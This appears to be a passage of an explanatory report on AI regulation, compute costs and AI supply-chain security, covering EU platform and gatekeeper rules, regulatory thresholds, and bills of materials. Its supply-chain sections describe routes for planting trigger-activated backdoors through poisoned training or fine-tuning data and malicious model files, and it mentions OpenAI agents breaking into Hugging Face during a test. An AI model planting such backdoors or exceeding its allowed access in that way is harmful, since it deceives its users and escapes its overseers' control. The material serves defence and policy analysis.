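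Earlier designations give OpenAI an argument for the narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. But private messages and public posts are easier to separate than search and chat. A single ChatGPT conversation can include both search and chat, and retraining the model to flatter users less could change its behaviour in both. If OpenAI assessed only the answers that used the web, it would have to split up what the user experiences as a single conversation.

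The wider reading is therefore more practical, although a court might decide that it stretches the term "search engine" too far. OpenAI's first risk assessment will provide some evidence of which reading the Commission follows. If the assessment leaves out long conversations without a web search and the Commission accepts it, Stan's reading will apply in practice.

### Two EU laws for one chatbot

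OpenAI also has duties under the EU's AI Act, including technical documentation and, for its most capable models, risk management. Mondaq warns that these duties do not fully match those under the Digital Services Act. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but the Digital Services Act focuses on a service and its effects on the public, while the AI Act focuses on a model and its capabilities.

Suppose ChatGPT encourages a teenager to follow a dangerous diet. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI has to consider how the service affects minors, including how it checks their ages and whether it keeps a worrying conversation going. Testing the model's skill at biology or hacking, which matters for the AI Act, would reveal little about these effects, just as studying teenagers' conversations would not show whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

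The AI Act partly addresses the overlap. Under Recital 118, a company that follows the Digital Services Act's risk rules for a model inside a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that those rules do not cover. This avoids some duplicate paperwork, but it makes the disagreement over whether chat counts as a search engine more important. If "search engine" is read narrowly, the Digital Services Act would cover less of OpenAI's service, and OpenAI would have to rely more on the AI Act.

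### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses reach, but to protect competition, so its duties fall on gatekeepers that businesses need to get to their customers. ITHome's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管* gives the usual thresholds for a service as operating in at least three EU countries and having more than 45 million monthly end users and more than 10,000 business users a year.

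Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, do not meet the Act's numerical thresholds. Counting users understates how many people depend on a cloud provider. A hospital that rents computers from AWS is one customer, although thousands of patients depend on those computers.

The Act lets the Commission designate a company anyway after an investigation. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025, and in June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) calls this unusual for a law built around numerical thresholds. The Commission's reasons, given in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), are that AWS and Azure have large turnovers, their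 investments seem to have outpaced their rivals', and their customers appear to find it expensive to leave.

AI strengthens this case in two ways. The Commission writes that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud provider. It also finds that AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of that new demand. Suppose a bank stores its records on Azure and wants an AI assistant to search them. Using a model that Azure offers is easier than moving the records elsewhere. The assistant then needs more computing power, which the bank also rents from Azure, making it even harder to leave.

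AWS and Microsoft disagree. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* cites an earlier AWS statement that European customers have more choice in cloud services than ever. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that AWS also complains of overlapping regulations and that Microsoft says regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud.

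Amazon's point about choice is relevant to new customers, but it does not answer the Commission's concern about existing customers, who may be unable to use that choice. Microsoft's objection is stronger. Google Cloud had 14% of the world market in early 2026, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, which supports starting with the larger two. However, Google also makes leading AI models. If businesses now choose a cloud provider for its AI, past market share may not predict well which provider they will depend on next.

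The Commission had planned a final decision for November but had not adopted one by 4 December 2026. CNA's sources expected it in December, with some new conditions that they declined to describe. After a decision, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply with rules that require them, among other things, to make their services work with competitors' products, let customers move their data and limit how much they favour their own products.

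These duties could help the bank change providers. The gatekeeper concept can work for cloud providers if regulators consider how much customers depend on a provider as well as how many users it has. But the concept deals with market power, so the duties would not require Amazon or Microsoft to check whether a customer was training a dangerous model. A government that wants cloud providers to watch for dangerous uses of their chips needs another rule.

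ChatGPT might also become a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Act lists search engines as a covered service, but not generative AI. OpenAI would still have to meet the Act's own tests.

### Users, turnover, training compute and tested capability

The AI Act uses a threshold that does not depend on customers at all. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This quantity is called training compute. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

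training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training needs about four more to work out how to change the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many tokens, it would need about 6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. Some newer models use only part of their network for each token, so only the parameters in use are counted.

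A developer can make this estimate before it has any customers. Company accounts show turnover, but someone has to test the model to measure its capability. The table applies each measure to a public chatbot, a cloud provider and a frontier model that only its developer uses.

| Measure | Public chatbot | Cloud provider | Frontier model used only inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Finds popular services, but the count may cover only one function | Misses most people who depend on it | Misses it entirely |
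| Turnover | Finds rich companies, but may miss a popular free service | Finds the largest providers | Finds the developer only if it earns enough from other products |
| Training compute | Finds models that were expensive to train, whatever their audience | Does not measure dependence on the provider | Finds the model before release |
| Tested capability | Finds dangerous skills, but not harm from mass use | Does not apply to the provider as such | Finds dangerous skills if testers get access |

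Turnover is a better criterion than user numbers for choosing which cloud providers to supervise. AWS, for example, had net sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, according to ITHome. But turnover would be a poor way to identify a dangerous model, because a developer can build one years before it makes a profit or sells anything.

The internal model has no users under the Digital Services Act, which counts people who receive a service that a company offers to the public. Even if the law counted employees, a developer with 5,000 of them would reach only about 0.01% of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to one million users would make no difference.

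Counting users can miss models that were never meant for release, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It can also miss companies that do have customers. Anthropic is one of the leading developers of frontier models, but it calculated that its average monthly users in the EU were "well below" 45 million in the six months to 31 October 2025.

Regulators could use training compute to identify models that developers keep inside the company, but a law must also apply to those models. The EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a developer might train a model with more than 10^25 operations and still have few obligations under the Act while it keeps the model internal. Legislators could extend the Act to internal models and still use training compute as the measure.

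Tested capability is closest to what regulators want to know about a dangerous model. It is less useful for deciding whom to supervise, because the regulator would have to test a model before knowing whether it had the right to demand a test. If testing were voluntary, a careless company could avoid supervision by not looking for dangerous skills. Testing can also be risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one test.

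User counts can also understate a model's importance. A developer may restrict its most capable model to a few customers because it is expensive to run, and that model would then rank below a cheap chatbot by user count.

### Why a model's abilities can change after release

Even a good measurement of a model may soon be incomplete. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules tied to models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Altman among them is Dan, not OpenAI's Sam. They divide these "non-model gains" into three types:

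- Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions.
- Systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools, carefully designed prompts and arrangements of several agents.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

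Inference gain is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a small model finds a working attack on a program in 2% of attempts. Someone who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success with no additional training compute, by the formula for repeated prompt injection attempts. Repeated attempts work well for cyberattacks because the attacker can usually tell which one succeeded. They work less well for tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

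In a real example from Goemans and colleagues, a new way of combining answers let a small model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. As examples of systems gain, they cite Google's Big Sleep and a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.

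A developer testing its model before release cannot try every tool and arrangement that outsiders will invent. Once somebody publishes a successful arrangement, others can copy it with little effort. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to ask what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. They also suggest supervising the systems built on models, the organisations that provide them, the agents and the clouds where they run.

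One objection is that the base model may still matter most. Goemans and colleagues write that complex systems can gain more from a stronger model, so a rule that identifies the strongest models also identifies the ones on which the most dangerous systems could be built. They accept that model rules remain useful and want to add to them, but this makes it harder to say how useful the additions would be. Their examples show that a system can gain capability from sources outside the model. To show that a regulator should shift its effort away from models, someone would have to measure how often a model below the threshold, with better software or more computing power, matches one above it on dangerous tasks.

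The additions also have drawbacks. Supervising every system built on a frontier model could bring thousands of small software companies under rules meant for a few developers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of their proposals may be impossible to carry out for practical, legal or technical reasons.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. A regulated company would answer for its procedures and activities as a whole. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too quickly for a separate rule on each.

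Much of their argument is against compute thresholds. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released the first version of o1, which gained much of its skill from a new kind of training and from thinking longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini was better at mathematics and programming than many frontier models, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

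The number of training operations is also hard to define. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, using text that another model generated with 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model crosses the AI Act's threshold only if the law counts the operations used to generate the text. Legislators must also decide whether to count failed training runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that American states would answer them differently and that developers would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

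As chips become cheaper, a fixed computing threshold also covers more ordinary models, and regulators with little technical staff have to spread their attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a rule that applies to companies rather than individual models to cover only a few firms, since they count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A threshold based on spending would also need updating, but a regulator could check a company's spending in the accounts it already keeps.

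The greatest advantage of this approach is that it covers models before anyone outside the company uses them. A regulator could ask how a developer protects its research secrets, whether its staff act on warnings, and what its unreleased models are doing. OpenAI's failure to connect its early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in was partly a problem with how the company operated, which examining the model would not have revealed.

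However, spending, like compute, is only an indirect measure of danger. Goemans and colleagues cite groups with few resources that built effective systems for finding software flaws, and an entity rule would miss them. It could also miss a company that copied a stronger model through distillation or started from an open-weight one, since both are much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch. In Anthropic's comparison, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at producing working attacks, and people who download it need not spend anything on research.

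Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want their approach to replace every other rule, and this objection is mostly a reason why it shouldn't. No supervisor can visit everyone who downloads a model, whatever threshold the law uses. But a small number of large developers still build the models that others copy, and an agency with 50 inspectors could realistically visit those developers.

Regulators should therefore use spending to decide which developers must open their records and unreleased models to inspection, and tested capability to decide how strictly each model must be guarded. Training compute can serve as an early warning when a developer below the spending threshold begins an unusually large training run. User numbers remain the best starting point for deciding which public chatbots to supervise for their effects on children or elections. An incident database could show whether the spending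 threshold was sending inspectors to the wrong companies, as it would be if most serious incidents came from developers below it.

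## Calculating what it costs to run AI at scale

A spending threshold can identify AI developers partly because a popular AI service keeps costing money after its developer has built it. Much of the law and economics of platforms assumes that software can serve more users at almost no extra cost.

### Marginal cost and platform dominance

Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit of something, such as service to one more user. For ordinary software it is close to zero, so the company's main expense is the fixed cost of writing the program, which it can divide among all its users:

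average cost per user = fixed cost ÷ number of users + marginal cost per user

Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on development. One offers a program that costs nothing to run, and the other offers a chatbot whose answers cost $60 per user in its first year.

| Users | Average cost of the program | Average cost of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $160 |
| 10 million | $10 | $70 |
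| 100 million | $1 | $61 |

A rival program with 10 million users costs ten times as much per user as a leading program with 100 million. For chatbots, the smaller company's cost per user is only 15% higher.

Network effects add to the leader's advantage, since people join the social network their friends already use. These effects and low marginal cost are the usual explanation for why a few platforms dominate, because the largest service is both the most useful and the cheapest to provide per user.

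Both effects are probably weaker for a chatbot. Someone who asks it about a tax form gains little from a neighbour using it too, although the developer may learn from their conversations and other companies may build tools for the most popular model. A few companies could still dominate AI, but more likely because chips and data centres are expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by April 2026 five operators of very large data centres owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

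### Training, copying and running a model

An AI model has three separate costs. Mistral Large 4, the French model whose weights were the earlier example of a file that could be stolen, illustrates all three.

The first cost is training the model, which Mistral did on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. This cost is fixed, like the cost of writing a program, because it doesn't depend on how many people later use the model.

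The second is copying, which is nearly free. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that the weights were available on Hugging Face. Anyone with a good internet connection and about a terabyte of storage can now download them.

The third cost is running the model, which uses chips and electricity for every answer. Copying the model file costs almost nothing, as with other software, but each additional answer costs money to generate.

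The marginal cost of an answer depends on whether the chips are busy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the initial cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost. If some chips are idle, another answer costs little more than the electricity. If they are all busy, the company has to make someone wait, take chips away from training or buy more. In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply, so the second case may be more realistic.

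### How many tokens a chip can produce

Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its documentation (Mistral, 2026), dated 5 November, lists 52 billion active parameters. The October preview had 49 billion, and using that figure would change the results below by about 6%.

At about two operations per active parameter, the model needs:

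2 × 52 billion = 104 billion operations per token

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice:

(0.3 × 10^15) ÷ (104 × 10^9) ≈ 2,900 tokens per second

This is a rough estimate of what is possible, and real systems may produce far fewer tokens. The calculation leaves out memory, but all 1.05 trillion parameters have to stay in memory in case the next token needs them. At one byte each, they take up more memory than one chip has, so the operator has to divide the model among several chips, which spend time exchanging results. Long documents also require extra operations to relate each new token to earlier ones.

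The chip also has to fetch parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. If it serves only one user, it may spend most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so each fetch serves several people. A large service can keep its chips busy more easily, an advantage that the chatbot table leaves out. Someone running a single private copy may get only a small fraction of the 2,900 tokens from each chip.

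### What 30,000 agents would cost

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second all day produces 4.32 million tokens. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so its output costs about $9 a day, and 30,000 such agents would cost about $272,000 a day. The October preview's documentation showed a regular price of $4.18, which Mistral had crossed out and replaced with $2.09. At the regular price, 30,000 agents would have cost about $540,000 a day.

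Output is only part of the bill, because an agent repeatedly reads its instructions, its earlier work and the results from its tools. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured this for programming agents. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output made up 3.6% of the tokens when the agents used little reasoning, but about 54% of the cost at the prices of another model, Kimi K3. Most of the rest was cached input, text that the model had already processed and could reuse at a discount. With the same mix of tokens, the daily bill for one agent at Mistral's prices would be:

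| Type of token | Tokens per day | Price per million | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 7.9 million | $0.70 | $5.54 |
| Cached input | 107.9 million | $0.07 | $7.55 |
| Output | 4.3 million | $2.10 | $9.07 |

The total is about $22 a day per agent, or $665,000 for all 30,000. An agent that spends half its time waiting for web pages to load would cost less. The choice of model can affect the cost even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared agents that answer questions about data and found that an average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with the open-weight model GLM. The most expensive model in the comparison cost $50 per million output tokens. At that price, output alone would cost nearly $6.5 million a day for 30,000 agents.

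### Whether AI is getting cheaper

The cost of running AI at scale depends on whether a customer wants the same quality as last year or the best model available. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running standard tests of AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell.

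*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a method that statisticians also apply to computers, whose quality may improve while their prices stay the same. It combined scores on many tests into one measure of each model's capability, then estimated how the price of a token changed at constant capability. It also tried to estimate the price of a completed task. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals for Gundlach and colleagues and a 95% interval for Zhu.

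| What the study priced | Period | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 times cheaper (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Competition mathematics at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7 times cheaper (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Programming problems at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 times cheaper (0.7 to 32.2) |
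| Tokens at constant capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Completed tasks at constant capability (Zhu) | Up to 16 months ending in July 2026 | No clear trend |

Gundlach and colleagues report that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The result for programming is weak because it rests on 13 observations and is consistent with no fall. The range also applies to customers who keep switching to the best-value model. When the researchers included every model, prices fell each year by a factor of 3.8 for the science questions and 7 for mathematics.

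The fall Zhu measured, 1.7-fold or about 40%, is much smaller, partly because it covers the whole market rather than only its cheapest options. It all happened in 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu explains that this estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, including by changing the amount of reasoning.

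Zhu calculated three series for completed tasks, using different methods and starting months. One rose by 36% a year, another rose by 120% and the third fell by 38%, but the uncertainty range for each included no change. The main difficulty was that Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the result for tasks in an earlier version of the paper, but neither the withdrawal nor these three series are evidence that tasks stopped getting cheaper.

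The best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even while the price of each calculation falls. If that price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many calculations, running the new top-scoring model costs ten times more.

### Capital spending in 2026

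Falling prices have not reduced total spending, because people use more AI and developers keep building larger systems. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four companies plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals cover all buildings and equipment, but Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that most of the third-quarter money went on chips and data centres.

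Finance.ua also reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion in that quarter, meaning they invested that much more than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Developers that rent their chips face similar growth in costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

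### What running costs mean for regulators

The cost of running a model gives regulators some control that they lack over ordinary software. A thief can copy the weights for almost nothing but cannot do much with them without chips. Thirty thousand agents produce 1.5 million tokens a second, which would take at least 520 chips by the calculation above, plus more to read the agents' input. Few people own that many chips, and a thief who rented them would need an account and a large budget. A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent that many and to investigate signs of misuse. It could start with the few companies that own most of the capacity.

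This control is better at limiting the scale of misuse than at preventing any particular harm. About 1,200 agents took part in the events around the Hugging Face break-in. Running them on Mistral Large 4 at the rate in the example would have cost about $27,000 a day, and 21 chips might have been enough for their output. A criminal group could afford that, though Mistral's model may not be capable of the same attack. A rule for customers who rent more than 500 chips would help against someone running millions of fraudulent conversations, but would probably miss a break-in like this one.

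The control also becomes weaker over time. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the work of the 30,000 agents would cost $67,000 to $133,000 a day after one year. At Zhu's slower rate, it would cost about $400,000 a day. Regulators who count chips need a different rate, because part of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold reduction each year to better models and software. At that rate, 58 chips could do the work of 520 after two years, so a chip threshold for customers would need to fall regularly to catch the same activity.

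Open weights weaken the control further because no developer can refuse a customer or close an account. A cloud company can still refuse to rent out its chips, but that only stops users who need them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. After that lag, someone who needs only one or two agents may be able to run them at home, where no cloud company would notice.

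Regulators can use checks on rented capacity to slow the large-scale use of a newly dangerous model while they prepare defences. They should not rely on those checks to stop a small group that needs only a few agents. How much time regulators gain depends on the disputed price trend. Artificial Analysis, the company whose token counts Zhu used, could help settle that dispute by repeating the counts every month.

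## Tracing the components of an AI system

An organisation that runs an AI model depends on data, programs and services from many suppliers, and any of them may turn out to be faulty. Software makers handle this with a procedure they inherited from manufacturing:

1. List the product's components in a bill of materials.
2. Verify that each component came from the right supplier and that nobody altered it on the way.
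3. Watch for reports of faults in anything on the list.
4. Replace a faulty component in every product that contains it.

For the second step, software makers mostly use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature also shows who published the file, because only the publisher has the secret key needed to make the signature.

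### How a bill of materials shortens a search

PyTorch is a widely used toolkit for building AI models. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes how the package imitated a real PyTorch component and stole data from users' computers. The package affected PyTorch's "nightly" test versions between 25 and 30 December.

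Suppose a company with 2,000 computers learned about the imitation "torchtriton" package in January. Few of its programmers would have recognised the name, because PyTorch's installer fetched the package for them. Without a bill of materials, the security team would have to examine every computer or ask every programmer what they had installed over Christmas. With an up-to-date bill for each computer, the team could search for the package and the dates, find perhaps a dozen machines, and replace the passwords stored on them. The bill would also need to record each package's source or hash, because the name alone might not distinguish the imitation from the real component.

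The bill would not have detected the attack. Someone had to discover the malicious package first, and the bill only shortened the search afterwards.

Signatures have a different limit. In 2020, attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and companies use, and hid malicious code in one of its updates. A signature could correctly confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but it would not reveal the malicious code.

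### A sample bill for a chatbot

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer questions about claims. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 20,000 past conversations with customers. It then connects the chatbot to its claims database and runs it on rented chips. The bill might look like this:

| Component | Can the insurer list it? | Can it verify it? | Can it replace it? |
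|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, by name, version and hash | The file, yes; its behaviour, only partly | Yes, but it must repeat the fine-tuning and testing |
| Base model's training data | Rarely in full | No | Only by changing to a base model trained without it |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes, because it has the conversations | Yes, by fine-tuning the base model again |
| Libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
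| Serving software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connected tools | Yes, but an outside service may change without notice | Partly | Usually |
| Cloud | The provider, but not everything the provider uses | Through audits and contract terms | Yes, but slowly and at some cost |

The libraries and serving software are ordinary programs, so the old procedure works for them. If someone reports a flaw in version 2.1 of a library, the insurer can install version 2.2 and keep the rest of the chatbot. "Verify" here means checking that the library is the one its makers published, not that it has no flaws.

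Training data is the hardest component to trace. The insurer did not collect it, and the developer may disclose only general categories such as "web pages" and "books". Even a complete list would not let the insurer remove one bad page from the finished model. Training adjusts the same numbers in response to a huge number of pages, so no part of the model file corresponds to a single page. The only sure way to remove a page's influence is to train the model again without it.

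Repeating the fine-tuning takes far less computing power than retraining the base model. If each of the 20,000 conversations has 500 tokens, the insurer has 10 million tokens of fine-tuning data. A base model may have 10 trillion training tokens, a million times as many. By the usual formula for training compute, one pass through the conversations therefore takes about a millionth of the computing power used to train the base model. An insurer that finds a poisoned conversation can delete it and fine-tune the original base model again, if it kept a copy of that model.

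If the insurer had rented a model over the internet, it would have no file to hash, and its bill of materials might contain only the model's name. Plexal and the Oxford centre warn that customers of such services have little oversight of the training data or the infrastructure behind the model.

### Poisoned data

An attacker who wants to give the insurer's chatbot a hidden weakness could poison data at several stages. Plexal and the Oxford centre describe three routes for a backdoor that a particular word or phrase triggers:

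- The attacker poisons a dataset that a developer uses to train the base model. The backdoor passes into the model and every chatbot built on it.
- The attacker trains a poisoned model and uploads it to a legitimate repository, where the insurer downloads it.
- The attacker adds bad examples during fine-tuning. The base model may already have passed its safety checks, so nobody notices unless the insurer tests the chatbot again.

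The attacker can also poison documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. These documents are easier to deal with because they are separate from the weights, so the insurer can delete them.

Finding a few bad pages in a large dataset is difficult. Suppose an attacker has planted 500 poisoned pages among 10 million. The chance that an inspector who reads n random pages will see at least one of them is approximately:

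1 − (1 − 500 ÷ 10,000,000)^n

An inspector who reads 1,000 of the 10 million pages has about a 5% chance of coming across a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about 60,000, and would still have to recognise the page as poisoned. A program can scan all 10 million, but only for patterns that somebody has specified or that differ noticeably from the rest.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it. It also suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing their answers. If one model behaves differently, its developers can investigate the data it learned from. This could work for a small model that sorts insurance claims, but few organisations could afford to train several versions of a large language model.

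Hashes and signatures cannot reveal poisoning that happened before publication. The centre writes that better methods, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, are still in development. Even a complete history might not reveal poisoning by the dataset's creator.

A bill of materials helps after somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned. If the bill lists that dataset, the insurer can find out whether its base model used it, and a large company can find every chatbot built on that model. Plexal and the Oxford centre recommend AI bills of materials as a defence against backdoors, along with monitoring and blocking known triggers. But blocking works only for triggers that somebody has found, and a bill of materials cannot show that a dataset is safe when nobody has reported a problem with it.

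It is hard to say how common data poisoning attacks are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that 2025 research found several organisations had been victims, but it gives no figures. Buyers therefore have reason to ask about poisoning, but they can't estimate its likelihood from this evidence.

### Malicious files in model repositories

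A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weights are harmless. To share a model, developers package its weights and related parts into a file, a process called serialisation. Some file formats can also contain instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker can add malicious code to such a file and upload it to a repository. The code then runs on the computer of anyone who loads the model, and it may steal passwords while the model answers questions normally.

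According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025 research found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular repositories without security checks flagging them. The centre does not say how many files the researchers examined or what share were malicious, so its account does not show how often scanners miss such files.

The best defence is a format that holds weights but cannot run code. Some loading programs also have a setting that reads only the weights. The Australian centre says these methods rarely have significant drawbacks and recommends using them wherever possible. Both methods are more dependable than scanning because they don't depend on recognising malicious code.

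Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights themselves, which antivirus software may not scan. A separate program must then reassemble and run them. The centre says that compressing a model or removing some of its weights can disrupt hidden malware and reduce some kinds of poisoning, but often makes the model perform worse.

The usefulness of signatures and bills of materials depends on where the attack occurred:

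| Attack | Would a signature catch it? | Would a bill of materials help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model file after its developer signs it | Yes | Yes, if it records the correct hash |
| Someone uploads a malicious model that imitates a well-known one | Yes, if the user checks for the real developer's signature | It helps find copies after a report |
| Someone hides code in a file before its developer signs it | No | It helps find copies after a report |
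| Someone poisons a web page before the developer collects it | No | Only if it lists the page or dataset |
| A developer deliberately builds in a backdoor | No | It helps find copies after a report |

### Where existing standards stop

Several governments now want organisations to extend bills of materials to AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea endorsed it. The agencies tell organisations to require and maintain a software bill of materials and an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents. They also recommend keeping a register of model versions that staff have tested and approved, and treating each new version as untested.

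For hardware and ordinary software, the guidance mostly tells organisations to continue with existing security practices. It is less definite about models, describing AI bills of materials as still emerging and warning that it can be hard to verify how well tools for detecting malicious models work. A buyer that demands an AI bill of materials may therefore receive one that leaves out the information it needs most. The contract should specify the contents, such as the datasets used for fine-tuning and the hash of the base model.

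Plexal and the Oxford centre also want to build on existing standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. They identify several places where these standards or the usual controls are inadequate:

- Buyers lack agreed measures for judging whether an AI service is secure.
- Data that one model generates to train another may not meet any quality standard.
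- Outside contractors often label training data, which makes errors hard to trace.
- In federated training, many separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and ordinary network monitoring cannot see what happens on each device.

The organisers of a September 2025 workshop use the term "grey zones" for areas where nobody clearly has control or responsibility. They surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before the workshop, and 78% (about 14 people) said their organisations had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. The sample is too small to describe businesses in general, and several of the organisations specialise in security. But the result suggests that even people who work on the subject can't produce a full list of components.

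An organisation can start by listing the components it can identify. A complete record of libraries, model versions and fine-tuning data would have helped in a case like PyTorch's, even if the base model's training data were marked "unknown". Including an "unknown" entry is better than omitting it, because the security team then knows which reports it will be unable to check.

### The "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic

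Buyers who cannot verify a model's behaviour from its file must rely partly on trust in the supplier. In 2026, the US Defense Department said it no longer trusted Anthropic and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute had started over the terms of the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models.

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

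The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on or disrupt it. Congress passed the law in 2010 over concerns about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The second law, section 4713 of title 41, covers federal purchasing and includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

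| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason about the definition | The law covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract | The law depends on what a supplier does, not why |

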